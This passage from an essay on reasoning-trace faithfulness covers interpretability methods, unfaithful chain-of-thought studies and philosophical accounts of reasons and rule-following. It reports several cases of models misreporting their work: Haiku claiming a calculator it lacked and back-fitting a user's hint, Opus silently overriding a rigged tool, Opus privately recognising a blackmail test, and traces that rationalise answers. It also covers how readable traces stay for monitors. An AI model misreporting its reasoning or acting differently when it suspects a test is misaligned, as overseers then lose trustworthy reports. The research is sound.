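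The second problem required cos(23423), which Haiku can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and gave a number. The researchers found no sign of a calculation in the graph and concluded that Haiku was guessing. They concede they may have missed something, such as a bias towards values that cosines often take.

In the third, Haiku had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5, the number it was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or the division made Haiku less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the trace ended at the new answer every time. In the square-root problem, Haiku reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

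Altering the trace would not have exposed this. If someone had changed the written 0.8 to 0.6, Haiku might well have answered 3, which would have correctly shown that the written number was a cause of the answer. But the test would not have shown that the 0.8 had itself come from the 4 it was supposed to support. Checking the number would not have helped much either, because the cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755, so 0.8 looks like ordinary rounding.

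The graph doesn't explain why Haiku used the user's hint at all, because the method takes attention patterns as given. It shows what information attention moved between tokens, but not why attention moved that information rather than something else.

### How often this works

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in these the researchers think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The three traces therefore show that the method can tell a faithful trace from two kinds of unfaithful ones, but not how common each kind is. The researchers also had a good idea in advance of what they would find in these three traces.

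Some of the tests are also weaker than they look. The way the researchers intervene guarantees certain effects on other features in the early layers, so the graph and the model automatically agree there. The researchers put most weight on changes in the model's output. In some cases, they had to push features far beyond their normal levels to change the output, which suggests that the graph left out parts of the mechanism.

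*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes applying the method to a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, during Anthropic's pre-release audit. The user asked Opus to run code for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The attribution graph showed that features for "ends in 91" were active while Opus was still reading the problem. When it wrote its reply, it attended to both this stored result and the tool's, but more strongly to the stored one.

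Opus gave the right answer, but a user would naturally have assumed that it came from the tool. That assumption would have been wrong, even though the user would have been justified in trusting a working calculator.

### Turning activations into text

The first evidence about the stored 491 had come from a different method, the natural language autoencoder, which the same paper introduces. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activations. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that lets the reconstructor do this well. The score is

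variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect reconstructor would score 1. If the average squared distance from the mean is 10 and the error is 3, the score is 0.7. The researchers first trained both models on summaries of text that another Claude model had written, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

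A high score means that a model trained to decode the text can recover a lot of information about the activations from it. The text may still be false as a person would read it, because the two models could learn a code, like the shifted one in the Catalan example, that allows equally good reconstruction. In some early runs without the initial training on summaries, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score kept rising.

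With that initial training, the text stayed readable. Paraphrasing it, reordering it or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so the information is probably in the text's ordinary meaning rather than its choice of words. But the text contained many false statements. For instance, the text for a passage about Korean history named a source that the passage never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true than those that appeared once.

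The share of false statements stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstruction score rose, which is the best evidence that reconstruction and truth are different. Deleting true statements harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify the false statements in any one text.

These checks only cover statements about the prompt, which anyone can read. A statement about the model's calculation is harder to check because the verbaliser, like a powerful probe, might compute 408 itself from activations that contain only 17 and 24. If it did, the reconstructor could learn to ignore the extra number, so the score would not necessarily fall.

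Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also edited the verbaliser's text and used the edits to change the model's activations. They gave Opus the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbaliser's text for the activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed rabbits to mice, "habit" to "house" and carrots to cheese in this text. They then reconstructed activations from the original and edited texts, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's own activations. Opus then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

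That result might only show that repeated mentions of mice in a text make a model write "mouse". Another test avoids this objection. Opus had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit mentioned no particular number. The setup was fragile, and the behaviour did not recur when the researchers used the public version of the model.

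So there is good evidence that some themes in the text correspond to something the model uses. If the text mentions a detail, such as a stored 68, that is a reason to look for it with another method, as the researchers did with the text about 491.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

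The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR with everything else removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each part as a set of logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per part, or about 45,500 in all. They also started from two ways of computing XOR and looked for places in the network that matched the intermediate steps of each. Both matched perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

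The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, but more than one circuit remained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that circuits are only one way to describe a mechanism, since researchers in the 1990s described some networks as machines that step between a finite set of states.

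One reply that Méloux and colleagues discuss is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Another reply is to prefer the simplest circuit, but they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one. They also grant that language models may differ from toy networks, though they think someone would have to show why the problem would disappear in language models.

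The toy case exaggerates the problem in one respect. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so many circuits fit the data, whereas a model that multiplies must get thousands of products right. Competing circuits also matter to the question of what an answer is based on only if they imply different answers to it. If every circuit that fits a model's behaviour on 17 × 24 includes something that represents 68, it makes little difference which circuit is otherwise correct.

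Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a deeper problem. They study causal abstraction, which is a general theory of when a network carries out an algorithm. The test is like the one with 19 × 24. The researcher picks an intermediate value in the algorithm, replaces it in the network with the value from another input, and checks whether the output is what the algorithm would give. Since one value may be spread over many activations, the researcher first translates the activations h into new coordinates with a reversible map φ, replaces some of the coordinates, and translates back:

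h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the chosen coordinates replaced)

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible function, then any network can be matched to any algorithm for the task under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that the activations still distinguish all the inputs. For example, if the activations contain 17 and 24 but no partial products, a complicated enough φ could calculate 340 and 68 from them and present these as coordinates. If a researcher then replaced 68 with 76, φ⁻¹ would give activations that make the network output 416. The test would succeed even though φ had done the multiplication.

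The researchers also showed this in practice with sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Using flexible maps, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to untrained language models with random weights.

The theorem does not apply if φ must be linear, as in most studies, but researchers then need a reason to believe that models store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the method partly by arguing that nobody had yet found a trained large language model that stores a causally relevant variable non-linearly, although small networks sometimes do. Sutter and colleagues' own results also give the method some support, because simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed. The complexity of the map needed therefore gives information about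 what a model has learned.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can link features that have no causal connection in the model and so imitate the variable that the researcher was looking for. In one case, the map made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. More flexible maps increase this risk, but less flexible ones can miss variables that the model does represent. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), a network and an algorithm can agree under every matching intervention without that agreement establishing where the network represents each variable.

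These results weaken the Dallas case less than they weaken a search for a chosen algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues learned their features from general text, without reference to Dallas, and labelled and grouped them before measuring the effect of suppressing them, so they had far less freedom to fit the answer they expected than someone who trains a map until it matches.

### From a mechanism to a reason

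Some researchers go further and locate reasoning itself in the activations. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares three hypotheses about what mainly carries a model's reasoning: the written trace, the path of its internal states, or the total amount of computation, whatever its form. The computation hypothesis explains why dots can sometimes replace a trace, but not why changing a few particular features improves a model's reasoning. The written-trace hypothesis does not easily explain why some traces misstate what caused an answer, or why some answers can be read from the internal states before they appear in the text. Wang concludes that researchers should treat internal states as the default object of study.

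Wang accepts that a trace can carry the reasoning when a task requires the model to write out its steps, for example when a separate program executes what the model has written. The general conclusion would be in doubt if experiments that held the amount of computation constant repeatedly found that changing the text had more effect than changing the activations.

But this comparison favours the activations, because written text can affect an answer only through them. If a model reads 68 in the text and adds it to 340, its activations represent 68, and changing them will change the total. An experiment on the activations therefore can't show that the text was irrelevant unless it also shows that the model would have had the 68 without reading it. Wang's proposal is reasonable advice about where to look, but it doesn't establish that an answer's basis is internal rather than written.

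Chalmers argues that to understand a model as people understand each other, researchers would have to identify its propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is raining or wanting to win a game, from its activations. Features usually correspond to concepts, and a list of active concepts doesn't show how they are combined. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if researchers could identify the complete proposition, they would still need to know whether the system treats it as a fact, a goal or a supposition.

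He therefore proposes "thought logging", a system that would list a model's most important attitudes over time. *Reason logging* would add links from earlier attitudes to later ones wherever the earlier one played a substantial role in forming the later. *Mechanism logging* would add the internal processes responsible. For 17 × 24, a log might read:

- Goal: give the product of 17 and 24.
- Judgement: 17 × 20 = 340.
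- Judgement: 17 × 4 = 68.
- Judgement: the product is 408. Reasons: the two judgements above.

No current method can produce such a log reliably, and Chalmers expects the project to take decades. He avoids the objection that models have no beliefs by using such terms broadly enough that even a thermostat represents a temperature and has a goal.

The weak point is the link labelled "reasons". Something that plays a substantial role in forming a judgement is a cause of it, but a cause can work in the wrong way to count as a reason, as with Davidson's climber. The log would list 68 as a reason even if the model had reached 408 from it by association alone.

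An attribution graph has the same gap. It can show that one group of features raised the activity of another, but much more is needed before the first group counts as the basis for an answer. The features must represent 68, which means that they respond to it in other problems and that the model uses them as that number. Their effect must depend on the number they represent, so that replacing 68 with 58 gives 398 and replacing it with 76 gives 416. The same process should work for other sums, as Turri's account requires, although no finite set of sums would satisfy Saul Kripke's sceptic, who doubts that any fact about a person determines which rule they are following. The model must treat 17 × 4 = 68 as true, not merely suppose it or repeat a user's claim in order to reject it. Doxastic accounts would also require a state that represents 340 and 68 as supporting 408.

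The circuit can show what the answer was based on even if that was a bad reason for it. Haiku's 0.8 was based on the user's 4, and would still have been based on it if the user had made the number up.

The Texas features meet most of these conditions. They respond to Texas in many other texts, replacing them with the California features changes the answer to Sacramento, and a prompt about Oakland produces a graph of the same shape. The swap doesn't test whether Haiku treated "Dallas is in Texas" as true. A researcher could test that by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that Dallas is in California in this story, then checking whether the Texas features still drive the answer.

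## What released models show in ordinary use and audits

A model's answers can cast doubt on its traces even when nobody has planted a hint or changed its activations. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and, separately, whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the Salar, a salt flat, is in Argentina, so the right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second.

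In one trace, the model compared hemispheres and correctly answered no to the first question. In another, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and also answered no to the second question. Each trace looks reasonable alone, but the two are inconsistent about whether the comparison is meaningful. The model answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

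### Opposite questions, same answer

The researchers wrote 4,834 such pairs, on subjects such as the release dates of films and the lengths of books, and collected ten answers to each question from each model. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
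- It did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

Suppose a model says yes to 60% of questions about which film came out later, when yes is right for only half of them. A pair of questions counts if the model always says yes to "Was A released later than B?", which is the correct answer, but also says yes to the reverse question eight times out of ten.

| Model | Pairs counted as unfaithful |
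|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04% |

A model can answer both questions correctly and still give reasons it didn't use, so the last figure does not show that 99.96% of Claude's traces were faithful. The researchers accept that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Claude also avoided some contradictions by not answering. It declined at least once on 27.1% of the questions with a short thinking budget, but on only 6.5% with a much longer one, when it contradicted itself slightly more often. The lowest rates may also be partly noise, since the researchers estimate that about 2% of their material is still ambiguous.

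Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models are biased towards an answer and then generate an argument for it. They also consider whether a question's wording instead affects which facts the model recalls. For the typical model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for the same film, with no change in the type of argument. If the model reached its answer by comparing a wrongly recalled date with the other film's, the trace was faithful.

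The researchers reply that the model gave the right fact for one question and the wrong one for its reverse, which suggests that it chose facts to fit the answer. I don't find this convincing, because they had selected pairs on which the model was mostly right in one direction and mostly wrong in the other, so they would have seen this pattern whatever caused the wrong dates. The model's overall lean towards yes is better evidence, since random lapses of memory wouldn't favour yes across a whole type of question. But the lean could work by making a wrong date more likely, just as a hint works by influencing the trace. Faulty memory is a poor explanation for another 18% of the pairs, in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, as with the river.

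Probes could partly predict from the activations, before the trace began, which answer the model leaned toward, but this doesn't show that the model used that information. Someone could test whether the answer depended on the date in the trace by writing in the correct date and letting the model continue. The answer probably depended on the date if it changed, and probably didn't if the model found another argument for the same answer.

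The same researchers also looked for invalid steps in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. One problem asked for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. For n = 2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, tried a = 1 and b = 2, which gives 14, not four times a square. It then wrote that careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, and gave the correct answer, n = 1. In a separate chat, the same model judged the step invalid.

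The written work did not contain the careful examination that the model claimed. But the model may really have guessed from one failed example, in which case the trace shows fairly openly that the answer had a bad basis. The model could also have remembered the answer, although models took similar shortcuts on the 2024 exam, which was too recent to be in their training data.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports more cases that nobody planted, in Qwen3-8B. Some of the model's reasoning traces gave no false reason but left out important parts of the decision. The researchers found these cases by changing the prompt and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. Interpretability tools did not improve on reading the transcript alone.

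### Traces that are hard to read

Some released models write traces that people struggle to follow. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a passage in a GPT-5 coding trace that included the phrase "Ear illusions" among unfinished sentences. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that reasoning models heavily overused words such as "marinade" and "overshadow" in their traces, often with several meanings.

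Striking excerpts don't show how common the problem is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) tested the raw traces of five models on hard questions they had answered correctly. A language model graded the traces for legibility, which is whether a person could follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contained every step a person would need to reach the answer. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored 97% to almost 100% for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage.

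Emmons and colleagues point out that these scores don't measure faithfulness. Well-written post-hoc reasoning would score perfectly on both. Low coverage can be more informative. Some of GPT-OSS-120B's final solutions appeared nowhere in its traces, so it must have guessed them or worked them out without writing down the steps.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, offer an explanation for why traces become hard to read. Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to keep its wording normal. They define a model's drift as

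drift = average over questions of D[human text ‖ model text]

where "text" means the trace and answer together, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that Bogdan and colleagues used for the importance of a sentence. They prove that drift has no upper limit under answer-based rewards, but does have one when a model learns by imitating a fixed set of examples. They also prove that for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher reward, and conclude that traces can't be kept readable without harming performance.

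The proof doesn't support that conclusion, because the definition counts answers as well as traces. People sometimes get 17 × 24 wrong, so a model that always wrote textbook working and then the correct answer, 408, would have infinite drift because it never made their mistakes. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model wrote the flawed reasoning people write on very hard problems and still got the right answer, its words must have changed meaning. But the model could instead write clear, correct reasoning that people rarely manage. DeepSeek's model performed slightly worse when it was rewarded for consistent language, which is more direct evidence that making traces readable reduces performance.

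Their experiments are more informative, though they cover only three small models and one set of school mathematics problems. Other models were given part of each trace, without the question, and predicted the answer that the model that wrote it would give. For Llama and Gemma, the answer was harder to predict after training on rewards than after training on written solutions, even among versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. This fits their hypothesis that wording drifts when a model has to learn something new.

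Sullivan and Koller also checked that their models used their traces to reach their answers, so a trace can become harder to read and still affect the answer. An odd passage in a commercial model's trace could be a private shorthand, as when the imaginary Catalan program adds 10 to every number. It could also be filler, or noise that doesn't stop the model from reaching its answer, since Puduppully and colleagues' model did just as well after training on traces with a tenth of their sentences scrambled. Telling these possibilities apart would require an experiment that deletes or replaces the passage.

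### A test that Opus recognised but didn't mention

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested it in a fictional scenario in which it learns that Kyle, an engineer who plans to shut it down, is having an affair. In one run, Opus decided against blackmail, gave ethical reasons, and never wrote that the situation might be a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then translated its activations into text with their natural language autoencoder. The text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

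To find out how often this happens, they applied the method to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They translated the activations at 50 random tokens of each response into text. They counted a response as showing recognition of a test if an automatic grader found it in at least one of the 50 texts. They then compared how often this occurred with how often Opus wrote that it might be in a test.

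| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluations with recognition in over 5% of responses, from activations | 10 of 16 |
| Of those 10, evaluations where Opus never mentioned a test in writing | 7 |
| Evaluations with recognition in over 5% of responses, from what Opus wrote | 1 of 16 |

The 5% threshold comes from a comparison with ordinary coding sessions, where the method counted 2 of 50 (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. But 50 sessions are too few to establish a background rate. If the true rate were 10%, a sample of 50 would contain two or fewer such sessions about 11% of the time. Small grading errors also add up, because one text in 50 is enough for a response to be counted. A grader that wrongly flagged one text in a thousand would count nearly 5% of responses by mistake.

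Opus often mentioned a test in writing in only one evaluation, the blackmail scenario, where the rate measured from its activations was lower than the rate measured from its writing. The researchers think the 50 tokens they used usually missed the short passage in which Opus raised the possibility. Even text generated from activations right next to such passages didn't mention a test, so the method can miss a suspicion that Opus has written down.

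The positive results have other possible explanations. On some capability tests the translated text named the benchmark, but Opus may only have recognised a familiar format. The translating model could also have inferred that a contrived story was a test, even if Opus hadn't. The translating model does invent things. According to The Decoder, its statements about general topics were right about 64% of the time, and its specific quotations and numbers only 24%.

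Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to address this by varying how test-like the situation was. When they steered Opus's activations towards a pattern associated with being tested, measured recognition rose on all six evaluations, and it fell when they steered the other way. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real users never increased measured recognition, though some of the decreases were small enough to be due to chance. These results are good evidence that the measure responds to something about tests, but weaker evidence that Opus believed it was being tested, because rewriting a prompt also changes its format.

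None of this shows that recognising the test affected what Opus did. If it would have refused to blackmail Kyle anyway, for the reasons it gave, its trace was faithful even though it left out the suspicion. The Decoder's headline that models are "faking" their traces goes well beyond the evidence. To show that the suspicion mattered, researchers would have to suppress it and find that Opus behaved differently. OpenAI and Apollo did something similar with other models' written traces. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed remarks about being tested and less common when they added them.

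In another case from the audit, observation still led to a cause. An early version of Opus sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the translated activations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and later found such examples in the data.

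### What outsiders get to read

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's trace is less informative about misbehaviour than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes mixed changes at other companies. Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its traces are still readable. Anthropic's automated audits still find unfaithfulness in traces, but less of it in its more powerful models. The companies use different tests, so their results can't be ranked against each other. A less informative trace may mean that a model leaves out more of what it relies on, or that it now needs to write less to act, and the scores alone don't show which.

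Outsiders can rarely check a model's raw reasoning traces, because the leading companies show users summaries instead. Davies and Bearman say companies do this because competitors could train their own models on the raw text, and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Some evaluators do get access, such as METR (2026), which had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw traces under a non-disclosure agreement, but OpenAI had to approve what METR published. When OpenAI published excerpts from its agents' traces in a report on misbehaviour, it added "plain-language interpretations", presumably because the originals were hard to follow.

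OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had solved the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, but the proof came with only a summary of the model's reasoning. The problem is to determine how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model proved that for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

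Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the model's chain of thought and that anyone could look at it. The released text was an abridged version that two experts had rewritten with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. Readers can't tell whether any smooth transitions between ideas came from the model or the editors, though the experts may have represented the main ideas accurately.

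The summary also can't show whether the model relied on its trace. Outside mathematicians confirmed that the proof is correct, but to find out whether the model needed a particular idea in its trace, someone at OpenAI would have to remove that idea from the raw text and see whether the model still found a proof.

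## The view that grounds lie in a shared practice of giving reasons

The mathematicians who confirmed the unit distance proof checked it against standards that mathematicians share, and they didn't need to know how the model had found it. On one version of the practice view, every answer gets its grounds in this way. 340 + 68 supports 408 because anyone who can multiply accepts it as a reason, and nothing in a model's activations could make it a better or worse one.

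Much of this view goes back to Wittgenstein. In *On Certainty*, he asks what entitles people to treat a calculation as sufficiently checked. He doubts that experience does, since it might have deceived them. He says that justification has to end somewhere, and that what remains is that this is how we calculate.

Suppose a teacher says that 17 × 24 is 408 because 340 + 68 is 408. If a pupil asks why 17 × 4 is 68, she can split it into 40 and 28. If he asks why 4 × 7 is 28, she can lay out four rows of seven counters and count them. If he asks why counting settles the matter, she has no more basic reason to give. Wittgenstein doesn't regard this as a failure. The chain of reasons ends in something people learn to do by practising sums, not in an unproved assumption.

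The chain of reasons would then not end in an inner process. Researchers who find 340 and 68 in a model's activations have learned where its answer of 408 may have come from, but they still need arithmetic to show that 408 is correct.

### Kripke's sceptic

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to count up in twos. He counts correctly to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, he says he went on in the same way. He understood the instruction to mean adding 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that, and every example he has seen fits this understanding. Explaining the rule in other words may not help, because he can misunderstand those too. It seems that any continuation fits the rule on some interpretation. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show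 this grasp in how they follow the rule or break it.

Saul Kripke turned this puzzle into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out in detail. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, quus:

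x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

If so, you should have answered 5. The suggestion is crazy, as Kripke says, but some fact about you ought to make it false. Your past answers don't rule it out, because they fit both functions. An instruction you gave yourself doesn't either, since the sceptic can reinterpret its words. Nor does a mental image or a special feeling of adding, because neither determines what to do with a new pair of numbers.

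The most popular reply is that you mean plus because you are disposed to give the sum. Kripke raises three problems for it. Dispositions are finite because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, so the sceptic can define a new quus that differs from plus only for those numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and on this account she would mean a function for which 28 is correct. Finally, meaning plus determines what you *should* say, while a disposition only shows what you will say.

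The second problem is easy to reproduce with a model. A model that adds 340 and 68 without ever carrying will answer 308 every time. Its behaviour and activations will fit "addition without carrying" perfectly. We can call 308 a mistake only by appealing to what the model was supposed to be doing.

### Would a complete circuit diagram answer the sceptic?

Suppose researchers had a complete and correct diagram of what a model does when it multiplies, leaving aside the problem that several circuits can fit the same network. The diagram could rule out a function like the original quus, for instance by showing that the model treats numbers above and below 57 alike. The sceptic would then propose a function that differs from multiplication only for numbers too long for the model to process.

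Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, draws on a 1984 lecture by Kripke to explain why more physical detail wouldn't help. He defines "nultiplication" as a function that gives the product of two numbers below some limit N, and zero otherwise. He sets N so high that nobody will ever meet a problem on which nultiplication and multiplication differ. A machine malfunctions only relative to a program, so we can't show that it multiplies by saying that it would give the product whenever it didn't malfunction. A device that returned zero for a pair of huge numbers would be faulty as a multiplier but working correctly as a nultiplier, and its physical description would be the same in both cases.

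The designers' intentions settle which program a pocket calculator should be running. Nobody designed a language model's way of multiplying, but its developers may have rewarded it for correct products, which seems to give it a purpose of its own. The sceptic can reply that training covers a finite number of problems, and that rewards for multiplying and for nultiplying would have been identical on all of them. If the rewards were for multiplying, that is because the developers meant multiplication by "×", and the sceptic can ask what makes it true that they meant this.

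A complete diagram of a model therefore wouldn't answer the sceptic, and neither would a complete diagram of a brain. But as long as everyone takes for granted what "68" and "+" mean, the model's diagram could still distinguish between the possibilities that researchers worry about, such as whether the model forgot to carry, used 340 and 68, or copied the answer from the user.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn tried to solve the problem of finite dispositions by comparing a person to a glass. A glass is disposed to break on a distant star, although nobody could get it there intact, so perhaps a person is similarly disposed to add numbers that are too long to read. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would be the same glass on the star, whereas a person would need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. We can't infer the person's own dispositions from the fact that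 such a brain would produce the sum.

Researchers can at least test a language model on longer and longer numbers. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave models a written procedure for adding two numbers: add the last digits and the carry, write down the resulting digit, and repeat with the remaining digits. The models had to write out every step and then the sum. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, got 90% of the sums right with five-digit numbers but only 39% with 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of its 90 correct answers with five-digit numbers came with a correct record of the steps.

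Barman and colleagues conclude that models have not really mastered this kind of rule. The drop in accuracy is evidence of a practical limit, but it doesn't bear on Kripke's problem, because the sceptic's doubt would remain even if every sum had been right. People also make slips when they write out 35 steps. In 66 cases, the model got the sum right but its record was faulty. A single wrong digit makes a record faulty, so the model may have followed the procedure and miscopied a step, or it may have added the numbers in some other way. By the standards of arithmetic, these 66 sums are as correct as the 24 with correct records.

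### Agreement with other people

In the solution he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke gives up the search for a fact inside the speaker and asks when people are entitled to say that someone means addition by "plus". They say it when the person's answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and any wrong answers are not bizarre. A model that usually answers 408 and occasionally 398 would pass, while one that answered 5 would not.

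Kripke also says that even a wrong answer should seem to agree with ours in procedure. This gives the process view some support, because Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit, which is not how anyone learns to add at school. Haiku clearly adds if only answers count, but if procedure counts too, people have to decide how unusual a method can be before it stops being addition, and they have to look inside the model to apply the criterion.

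Wright (1984) argues that the community "ultimately fares no better" than the individual when it comes to objective meaning. A community, like an individual, has done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can ask what makes it a community of adders. Boghossian similarly objects that the criterion for saying that someone means addition is itself a rule, so if no facts determine what a rule requires, none determine whether people have applied the criterion correctly.

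Followers of the later Wittgenstein can reply that both objections demand another layer of justification beneath the practice, when the point of *On Certainty* was that there isn't one. *Machines of Meaning* (2024), for example, traces the norms of language to its social function. The reply is consistent, but its defenders can say only that people who multiply accept 408 and correct anyone who says 418, not that some deeper fact makes them right to do so. Many philosophers find that hard to accept about arithmetic, and nothing about language models will settle the question for them.

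Barman and colleagues doubt that even this solution covers models. An ongoing practice of correction holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model under test is compared only with a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements about particular cases. This contrast is weaker in ordinary use, where people often tell models that they are wrong, but those corrections may not last. A child who learns that 17 × 4 is not 58 should still know it next week, while a model may have lost the correction by the next conversation unless the software saves it or the developers train on it.

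### Sellars and the space of reasons

The best-known slogan of the practice view, the "logical space of reasons", comes from Wilfrid Sellars's "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956). Sellars argued that to call a state knowledge is to place it in this space, where people justify and are able to justify what they say, rather than to describe it empirically.

Sellars was arguing against the idea that some knowledge, such as the knowledge that an object is green, needs no support from anything else the person knows. A light sensor could respond reliably to green things without knowing that anything is green. On his account, someone who reports "This is green" knows it only if they also know that such reports are a reliable sign of green things in normal light. They must be able to offer the report as a reason, not just produce it at the right moment.

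On this account, a probe's reading of 408 from a model's activations would be more like a reading of the light sensor, in that it describes a state. Saying that the model *knows* the product also claims that 408 has support and that the model could call on that support. Finding the number in the activations doesn't show either.

Critics usually object that Sellars demands too much, since infants and animals seem to know things they can't justify. Defenders of the process view can also make a more modest reply. Even if saying that someone knows something doesn't describe an inner state, it may be true only if that person is in a suitable inner state. Similarly, a banknote must come from the right press to be genuine, even though calling it genuine doesn't describe its ink and paper. People might likewise withdraw the claim that a model knew the answer if they learned that it had copied 408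 from the user's brother.

### Commitment, entitlement and keeping score

Robert Brandom turned Sellars's picture into a detailed theory in *Making It Explicit* (1994). In his account, anyone who asserts something undertakes a *commitment*, much as someone who makes a promise does. Other people can then ask whether the speaker has adequate support for the commitment, which Brandom calls *entitlement*. People keep track of their own commitments and entitlements and those of others, a practice he calls scorekeeping. They usually presume that a speaker is entitled to a commitment until someone gives a reason to question it.

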